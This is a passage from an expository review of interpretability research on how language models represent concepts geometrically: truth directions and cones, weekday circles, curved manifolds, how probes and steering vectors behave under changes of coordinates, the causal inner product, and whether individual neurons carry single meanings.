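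The evidence for meets is weaker than the evidence for attributes. For "horse" and "zebra", the highest-ranked candidates for the meet were words such as "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. This is probably due to the scoring rule. Xiong gives each concept a strength for every attribute, and gives the meet the *lower* of the two strengths. Horses have a low strength for stripes, so the meet hardly requires stripes, and a pony qualifies. The exact definition requires every attribute of either concept, so the meet should get the higher strength. The scored meet is therefore closer to a join, which should capture what horses and zebras have in common.

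### Cones of truth directions

Truth might also need more than one direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several perpendicular directions that each control whether a model calls a statement true. Given such directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length 1, they consider every mixture

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 .$$

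These mixtures form a cone. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, like the corner that contained the eagle and the falcon. Its points are directions in which to push an activation, so the cone does not describe where the activations of true statements lie.

Yu and colleagues gave five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. They then searched for vectors with three properties. Adding the vector should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, removing the activation's component along it should make the model answer "No" to a true one, and responses to unrelated instructions should barely change. They tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched.

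| Directions in the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Four | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Five | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone reverses the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that truth has more structure than a single axis.

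A model that used only one direction could produce much of this pattern. Suppose it answers "Yes" whenever the activation lies far enough along $w$, and $w$ is an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions. Each of the five has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $w$, so pushing the activation far enough along any of them, or along any mixture in their cone, also moves it far enough along $w$ to produce a "Yes".

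Deleting a component is a stricter test. If the activation points along $w$, deleting one of the five directions removes only a fifth of the signal, which often won't reverse the answer. But if activations of true and false statements share a large component along the deleted direction, deleting it would move all of them a long way, with the same effect as a push towards "No".

The search also selects for any direction that controls agreement. Asking "Is the following statement false?" would help to separate agreement from truth, because a push towards "true" should then produce "No", while a push towards agreement should still produce "Yes". When Yu and colleagues lifted the restriction on answers, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions are not tied to two English words, but they could still control either truth or agreement.

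Yu and colleagues compared the cones' axes with the ordinary difference between average activations. In Gemma 9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that difference, and the other axes had cosines within a hundred-millionth of zero. Yu and colleagues interpret these other axes as additional structure. But even unrelated directions are rarely that close to perpendicular, so the near-zero cosines probably come from the search procedure, not from the model.

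### How many dimensions correctness needs

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of a related property, whether an answer is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and supplied right or wrong answers. They then recorded the activation at the last token in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B.

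They counted dimensions using partial least squares, which finds the direction whose scores vary most closely with the labels, then another that adds to it, and so on. With two classes, the first direction is the difference between the class averages. They trained a probe on the first few directions and measured its AUROC on new questions.

| Directions used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
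| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.939 |

Every model scored highest with two to eight directions. A conference abstract of *The Confidence Manifold*, which covers nine models, gives the range as three to eight.

A linear probe on eight coordinates still computes a single weighted sum, which corresponds to only one direction in the full activation space. The additional coordinates help in finding a good direction, as the second axis did in the earlier example of coastal and inland cities.

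The count also depends on the amount of data. Cho and colleagues explain that beyond the peak, the probe uses its limited labels to fit directions that contain mostly noise. With many more labelled answers, it could probably use more directions, so the range of two to eight partly reflects the size of TruthfulQA.

Within this small subspace, a flat boundary separates correct from incorrect answers about as well as a curved one. Cho and colleagues classified each answer by whether its activation was closer to the average correct answer or to the average incorrect one. The boundary of this rule is a hyperplane, by the calculation for prototypes. The rule scored within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe, as did several methods that allow curved boundaries, such as labelling each activation like its nearest neighbours. Giving each class two or three prototypes instead of one lowered the score by 1.3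 to 2.4 percentage points. Correct and incorrect answers therefore look like two clouds of similar shape with different centres, which is close to what Gärdenfors's account would predict.

The result is less general than the abstract's statement that no nonlinear classifier does better than a linear one, because partial least squares keeps the directions that are linearly related to the label. If correct answers lay at two opposite corners of a square and incorrect ones at the other two, the two classes would have the same average, and the method would tend to discard the directions that form the square before any nonlinear classifier could use them. Running the nonlinear methods on the full activations, with enough data to train them, would test for such patterns.

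Cho and colleagues also looked for the dimensions that affect the predicted label when someone intervenes on them. They trained a rotation of activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse the label. In five models, this worked best with between one and five coordinates, though other numbers of coordinates worked almost as well. In the Llama model, the score was 0.944 with three coordinates and 0.935 with 32.

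Steering along the probe's direction changed some of the answers that Qwen2-7B wrote, but most stayed the same. The share of wrong answers fell from 61% at the strongest push towards "incorrect" to 52% at the strongest push towards "correct", while random directions changed it by less than one point.

Each dataset has its own small subspace. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of invented answers, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A region that covered every kind of correct answer could therefore need more dimensions than the subspace for any one dataset. Cho and colleagues also did not test negation, the case that led Bürger and colleagues to a second dimension for truth.

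### Weekdays on a circle

A flat boundary describes the concept well in all these cases, but it doesn't describe the days of the week well, because they have a cyclical order. If a model placed them along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart, although Monday comes directly after Sunday.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. It calls a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The position of a place, for example, might split into latitude and longitude, which are independent. Dog breeds are never active together, because a dog can belong to only one breed.

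A circle passes this test. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, their squares always add up to 1, so knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, because a circle is unchanged by rotation. It is also not true that one coordinate is usually zero while the other is active. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, a narrow band along any straight line contains at most two of them.

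Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features without knowing in advance what to look for. An autoencoder that has to describe a circle with very few active directions at a time tends to learn many directions spread around it, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar ways. So they grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

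A circle is well suited to questions such as "What day is four days after Friday?". If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, Friday is at 205.7. Four more days add another 205.7, for a total of 411.4 degrees. That is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. The circle takes care of the return from Sunday to Monday. In coordinates, adding angle $b$ to angle $a$ gives

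$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a \sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b .$$

These formulas multiply coordinates together, which a weighted sum cannot do, so a model needs a nonlinear step to compute them. Earlier researchers had found that small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic use such a method, called the clock algorithm.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved problems about days and months. They conclude that both models use the circles to work out the answers, and that the basic unit of the computation is the whole circle, not a single direction within it. Mistral's circle of weekdays also reflects continuous time, which would be surprising if the model had stored only seven separate points. The interventions are better evidence than the plots alone because a shape can appear in a plot without playing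 a causal role, as with the U-shaped curve that other researchers found for numbers in GPT-2.

### Curves that bend through more dimensions

The shape of a curve determines what a linear probe can recover from it. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe can separate the weekend from the other days. Along the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday, those two days score 0.90, Monday and Friday score 0.22, and the rest score below zero. But no linear probe can pick out just Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because a straight line cuts a circle into two unbroken arcs, and any arc containing those three days also contains Tuesday or Thursday.

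A line has the same problem with years. If a model stored release dates along a single direction, a linear probe could separate works released before 1980 from later ones, but it could not single out the 1980s, which lie in the middle. One bend is enough to change this. Let $t$ be the time in decades, and place each year at the point $(t, t^2)$ on a parabola. The decade centred on $s$ consists of the years with $(t-s)^2 < 0.25$, and

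$$(t-s)^2 = t^2 - 2st + s^2 .$$

For any fixed $s$, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, so a straight line can separate any decade on the parabola from the others. Storing time along a curve is therefore useful for a model that has to respond differently to the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2000s.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method for finding such curves. An ordinary probe tries to predict a fixed quantity, such as the year. Modell's probe also learns *which* functions of the year the activations can predict. It looks for a function $f$, weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise the average of

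$$\big(f(z) - w\cdot x - b\big)^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation and $z$ the year. The function has to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would fit perfectly, and an additional penalty keeps it smooth. The method then looks for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it finds the direction $u_k$ in which each function $f_k$ moves the activations. The estimated curve is

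$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z) .$$

Modell applied this to Llama-2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, using half for training and half for testing. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year, which agrees with the straight direction Gurnee and Tegmark reported. After a rotation that made the top five functions easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test half. For places in the United States, the method found a curved sheet on which many of the functions picked out individual states.

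The method assumes that an activation is the sum of two independent parts, one for the date and one for everything else. But a song's release date is related to its genre. Most disco songs, for example, come from the 1970s. If Llama has a direction for disco, that direction will help predict the decade, and the probe may include it in the curve for time.

Modell also used the curve for steering. He asked Llama for the release dates of 1,400 works and added a multiple of $\phi(z)$ for a chosen year $z$ to the activation at the end of the title. In the earlier layers, this made Llama more likely to name a year within two years of the target. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Llama still almost always completed the prompt with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. So the curve influences the answers, but Modell compared the steered model only with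 the unsteered one. Comparing it with a model steered along the straight direction for the year would show how much the bends contribute.

Modell and colleagues had earlier approximated such shapes with graphs that connect neighbouring activations, much like the graphs that Tětková and colleagues use to measure convexity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of how a model counts, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found such shapes by dividing the range of a quantity into intervals and training a linear classifier for each. To count or do arithmetic with weekdays, a model has to compute with a position on a curve and not just store it.

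### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

A circle is curved, but it lies in a flat plane. If $c$ is its centre, $r$ its radius, and $u$ and $v$ two perpendicular directions of length 1, each point on it is

$$c + r\cos\theta\; u + r\sin\theta\; v .$$

The activation is therefore still a sum of directions multiplied by strengths, and a weighted sum can still recover each strength. The circle differs from the simplest picture in that its two strengths depend on each other and mean little separately. For example, a value of 0.62 along the direction for Wednesday could indicate either Tuesday or Thursday.

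Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and the circles refute it. The other is that an activation is a sum of a few active features from a very large stock, and the circles are compatible with that. In their revised version, each feature is a short vector $f_i$ with its own small subspace, and the activation is

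$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where the matrix $V_i$ places $f_i$ in activation space and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. The original hypothesis is the case in which every $f_i$ is a single number. Modell likewise considers curves and sheets compatible with the hypothesis, because their shapes determine what linear probes can find.

The revised version would be trivially true if it didn't limit the dimension of the subspaces. Any seven points lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions, so the average activations for the seven weekdays would fit into a linear subspace however they were arranged. The finding is informative because the circle needs only two of those six dimensions, puts the days in order, and affects the model's arithmetic.

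The revised version also requires the parts to add up without affecting one another. If the weekday circle were oriented one way in a sentence about holidays and another way in a sentence about work, no fixed $V_i$ would describe it. Finding a circle in one set of prompts can't rule out such a change in orientation.

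## How the choice of coordinates and distance affects the evidence

The activations for the weekdays lie on a circle only in some coordinates. Stretching one axis turns the circle into an ellipse, which changes the days' distances from the centre but keeps them in one plane and in the same order. The plane and the order could therefore be facts about the model even if the circular shape results from the choice of coordinates. The same doubt applies to most geometric findings in this field, though some depend less on that choice than others.

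### A change that keeps boundaries but not angles

The map that sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$ slides points sideways in proportion to their height, and subtracting the second coordinate from the first undoes it. The map sends the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

Yet any two groups of points that a straight line could separate before the map, a straight line can still separate afterwards. If the old line came from a probe with weights $(w_1, w_2)$, then the weights $(w_1,\, w_2 - w_1)$ give every moved point its old score:

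$$w_1(x + y) + (w_2 - w_1)\,y = w_1 x + w_2 y .$$

If the next step of a network takes weighted sums of these coordinates, the same correction to its weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. The separability of the groups is then evidence about what the network computes, but the angle between the two vectors is not.

### Probes and displacements

A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of thing because they change differently under the map above. Researchers often treat them as the same kind because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose $x$ measures how true a statement is and $y$ how formal it is. The probe for truth is $(1, 0)$, and the steering vector that raises $x$ by 1 is also $(1, 0)$. After the map, the probe becomes $(1, -1)$ but the steering vector is still $(1, 0)$. Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by 1.

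Someone working in the new coordinates might use the probe's weights as a steering vector. They would add $(1, -1)$, which is $(2, -1)$ in the old coordinates. This would make the activation two units truer, but also one unit less formal, a side effect that the probe's score does not measure.

In general, if a matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, a displacement $v$ and a probe $w$ change as

$$v \mapsto Av, \qquad w \mapsto A^{-\top} w,$$

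where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ with rows and columns swapped. These two rules keep $w \cdot v$ the same. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements works consistently under every invertible $A$, apart from the useless one that always returns zero. Copying the numbers is consistent only if the allowed changes are rotations and reflections. If only the direction matters and not the length, rescaling all axes equally does no harm either.

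This gives another possible reason why mass-mean directions usually steered LLaMA-2-13B better than logistic regression directions in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. The difference between two average activations is already a displacement. Logistic regression instead produces a probe, and the effect of using a probe as a displacement depends on the coordinates in which the activations happened to be stored.

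The reverse problem arises when the plain mass-mean vector $\theta$ serves as a classifier. The covariance correction solves it. Under the change of coordinates $A$, $\Sigma$ becomes $A \Sigma A^\top$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ becomes $A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, which is how a probe should transform. The corrected probe therefore classifies activations the same way in any linear coordinates.

### Three groups of changes

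Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes count as changing only the description. They specify these changes with a mathematical group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The transformations in their three main groups all have the form $h \mapsto Ah + t$, where $t$ shifts every point equally.

| Group | Allowed $A$ | What survives |
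|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix | Straight lines, midpoints, convexity, separation by a hyperplane, the dimension of a subspace |
| Similarity | Rotations and reflections, with one scale for all axes | All of these, and also angles between displacements, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours and the main directions in PCA |
| Isometry | Rotations and reflections only | All of these, and also lengths and distances |

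A finding that holds under every invertible affine change of coordinates is the strongest kind, because it depends least on how the space is described. But ignoring all such changes can make a similarity score uninformative. When a space has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, an invertible affine map can turn almost any set of activations into almost any other, so the score would be the same for almost any two models.

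A complete claim names the group of coordinate changes, the object (a displacement, a probe or a subspace), the procedure that finds the object, and the property the object is supposed to have. Changing coordinates before running the procedure should have the same effect as changing them afterwards. The difference of averages meets this condition under any affine change. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty does not, because the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, and only isometries preserve lengths.

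An analysis can also switch from one mathematical object to another partway through. Yao and colleagues point to work by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added a difference of averages to the activations, so the vector's length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along the same vector, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but concluding that a single direction controls refusal treats the vector and its direction as the same object.

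### What the architecture allows

Researchers can't freely choose the group of coordinate changes, because the model's design already allows some that leave its behaviour unchanged. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, these include all rotations, which preserve cosines and distances. Inside an attention block, they include a much wider range of changes.

An attention block computes a *query* $q = W_Q x$ from one token and a *key* $k = W_K y$ from another, and uses their dot product $q \cdot k$ to determine how much the first token draws on the second. Replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, for any invertible $\Lambda$, leaves every dot product unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between two copies of a model that compute the same function.

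Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the keys and queries by an angle that depends on the token's position. The coordinate changes that preserve the model's behaviour are then limited to separate rotations and rescalings of each pair, but these can still change the cosine between two keys. For example, the keys $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ are perpendicular, but doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key gives them a cosine of 0.6, and halving the same pair in every query leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

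This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two equivalent copies of a model could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose comparing keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores:

$$\text{average over all queries } q \text{ of } \big(q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2\big)^2 .$$

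Equivalent copies of a model have the same products, so this average is the same in all of them.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about the actual model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such facts describe one training run, and that anyone who wants to generalise from them should first show that they recur when training starts from different random weights.

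### The formal linear representation hypothesis

The difference between probes and displacements appears in the best-known formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from a model's last step, which gives the next word $y$ after a text $x$ the probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

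The vector $\lambda(x)$ is the *embedding* of the whole text so far, and $\gamma(y)$ is the *unembedding* of one word. A concept is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as gender, and pairs like "king" and "queen" define it. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely. Gender and English-to-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

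The hypothesis then has two versions:

- In the unembedding version, the difference $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of one vector, $\bar\gamma_W$.
- In the embedding version, the difference between two texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," is always a positive multiple of one vector, $\bar\lambda_W$. The two texts must change the odds of the concept $W$ without affecting any concept that is separable from it.

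Park and colleagues prove that $\bar\gamma_W$ acts as a probe. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$. Unlike a trained probe, $\bar\gamma_W$ isn't affected by accidental correlations, for instance if French texts were more often about men. The other vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, acts as a displacement. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes the concept more likely without changing the probabilities of separable concepts.

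### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The formula for $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't favour any particular one, since replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose one by its meaning. In a *causal inner product*, separable concepts are perpendicular:

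$$\bar\gamma_W^\top M\, \bar\gamma_Z = 0 .$$

If enough separable concepts exist to span the space, the same matrix $M$ turns each concept's probe into its displacement, $\bar\lambda_W = M \bar\gamma_W$.

The vectors from the opening example show how this works. Let $(1, 0)$ be the unembedding direction for male to female and $(1, 1)$ the one for lower case to upper case. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the text's vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 1. The matrix

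$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes the two directions perpendicular and turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$. Adding this vector still favours "queen" by 1 and has no effect on capitals.

To estimate $M$ for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that the values of any two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. They don't assume this for words in running text, where gender and language might well be correlated. This assumption narrows the choice of $M$ but leaves one free number for each dimension, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B. They found no principle for setting these numbers and chose the simplest option, which makes $M$ the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using this $M$ is equivalent to *whitening* the vocabulary, which means stretching the space until the word vectors are spread equally widely in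 every direction.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For 26 of them, word pairs left out of the estimate lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions of most concepts were nearly perpendicular, apart from those of related groups such as verb forms. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. In one test, steering changed the model's most likely word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

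### Whether whitening creates the right angles

The near-perpendicular concepts are the weakest part of this evidence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper on categories, which uses the same whitening, with words that should not fit the pattern. Joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories containing words like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" gave the same result as real ones. Real categories also gave this result when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

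They give the simple case of a space with at least as many dimensions as there are words. Whitening can then make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, so any way of sorting the words into groups and subgroups will produce the predicted right angles, even an arbitrary one. Real vocabularies have many more words than the space has dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

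The follow-up paper did include a comparison with random vectors. The vector from "animal" to "mammal" was nearly perpendicular to "animal", but this was no longer true when a random vector replaced "animal". Lee and colleagues point out that this difference is almost guaranteed, because if $r$ is a random vector, then $(v_{\text{mammal}} - r) \cdot r$ is about $-\lVert r \rVert^2$, which is never near zero.

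The steering results don't provide independent support either. At the last layer, adding $\alpha \bar\lambda_W$ changes the log odds between two words by exactly $\alpha$ times the causal inner product between $\bar\gamma_W$ and the difference of the words' unembedding vectors. The experiment therefore measures the same alignments again. The results on held-out word pairs and Wikipedia passages are better evidence, because whitening alone would not produce them.

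Truth fits this framework badly. Golechha and colleagues note that the framework requires concepts that a pair of single words can express, and it is unclear which pair would define truthfulness. Park and colleagues say they don't address the middle layers, where most truth probes work. Xiong applies the same change of coordinates to word vectors, but mainly tests half-spaces, which don't depend on right angles.

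### What this means for earlier results

If a hyperplane separates true statements from false ones, or physics abstracts from biology abstracts, the two groups remain linearly separable after any affine change of coordinates. But a training method may find a different hyperplane in the new coordinates. For example, Bajwa and Poesio rescaled each coordinate before applying an L2 penalty, and a different rescaling would have led to a somewhat different probe.

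Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the cosine between two probes, so in the residual stream this cosine describes the model and not just the axes. It is still a poor guide to whether the probes agree. The Mahalanobis cosine stays the same under any affine change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the probes, and it also predicted transfer better. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector needs more justification because it compares two different kinds of object.

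K-means assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, so its regions depend on the scale of each axis, though not on rotation. For example, if an activation is at the origin and two centroids are at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the second is nearer, but halving the horizontal coordinates makes the first nearer. The mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted have a noise term with a separate variance for each coordinate, which can adjust when an axis is stretched. However, rotating the residual stream could change which regions fit best, even though the model would behave identically. Fitting the mixture again after a random rotation would show how much this matters.

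The size of an intervention is meaningful only relative to a fixed scale. Yao and colleagues note that residual-stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so a step of the same length is a weaker intervention in a later layer. Kenneth Li and colleagues dealt with this by measuring steps in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction.

The choice of scale also affects the usual control, which pushes activations the same distance in a random direction. The activations Ying and colleagues studied barely varied along most of their dimensions, so most of a random push would go into dimensions the model hardly uses. This makes the control easier to beat than it sounds. Drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations would be a harder test.

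### Neurons as natural axes

The choice of coordinates matters less where the model itself has preferred axes, as it does in a feed-forward block. The block computes a weighted sum for each of its neurons, passes each sum separately through a nonlinear function, and adds up the results. Rotating the neurons' values before the nonlinear function would change the output, so the neurons are real parts of the computation, though this doesn't show that each one has a meaning.

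For years most researchers thought that individual neurons did not correspond to single features. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out another possibility: features could be exactly perpendicular to one another and still not line up with the neurons, which would make every neuron appear to respond to a mix of features.

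Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish the older view but argued against it in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it.

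Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, according to figures reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. When a neuron responds to several things, Cammarata thinks they usually developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Another seemed to respond to "pr", random-looking web addresses and some Bengali, but decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali produced more words with "pr".

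Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. The methods and criteria changed between the two counts, so the increase doesn't measure a change in how readable the neurons are.

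Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found some support for the general idea in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons directly to trace how a model produces an answer.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look mixed. Someone who has already seen a neuron's strongest examples can often think of a label broad enough to cover them. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account, since a neuron for pointed objects might behave unexpectedly in combination with others.

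The audit would be more convincing if it included a comparison with random directions, studied just as patiently. Early results on image networks conflicted. One team found random directions as meaningful as neurons, while a later team found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *How to understand “individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space”?*. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components did better than neurons on both completeness and interpretability in AlexNet, an older image network.

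The answer may also depend on the network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that changing the nonlinear function raised the share of easily readable neurons from 35% to 60%, possibly by making other features harder to find. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, still found it useful to split neurons up. They search for rotations of a neuron's weights that strongly single out a few words, which they take as a sign of one coherent concept.

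If neurons turn out to be good units, they would offer a better way to test the truth directions that researchers look for in the residual stream, though they wouldn't supply axes for the stream, which has no neurons of its own. A neuron's input weights are a probe on the stream, and the multiple of its output weights that it adds to the stream is a displacement. The product of a proposed truth displacement $v$ with a neuron's input weights shows how strongly that neuron would respond to $v$, apart from the rescaling step, and is the same in all linear coordinates. A researcher could list the neurons that respond most to $v$, check what else activates them, and switch them off to see whether the model's answers about true and false statements change.
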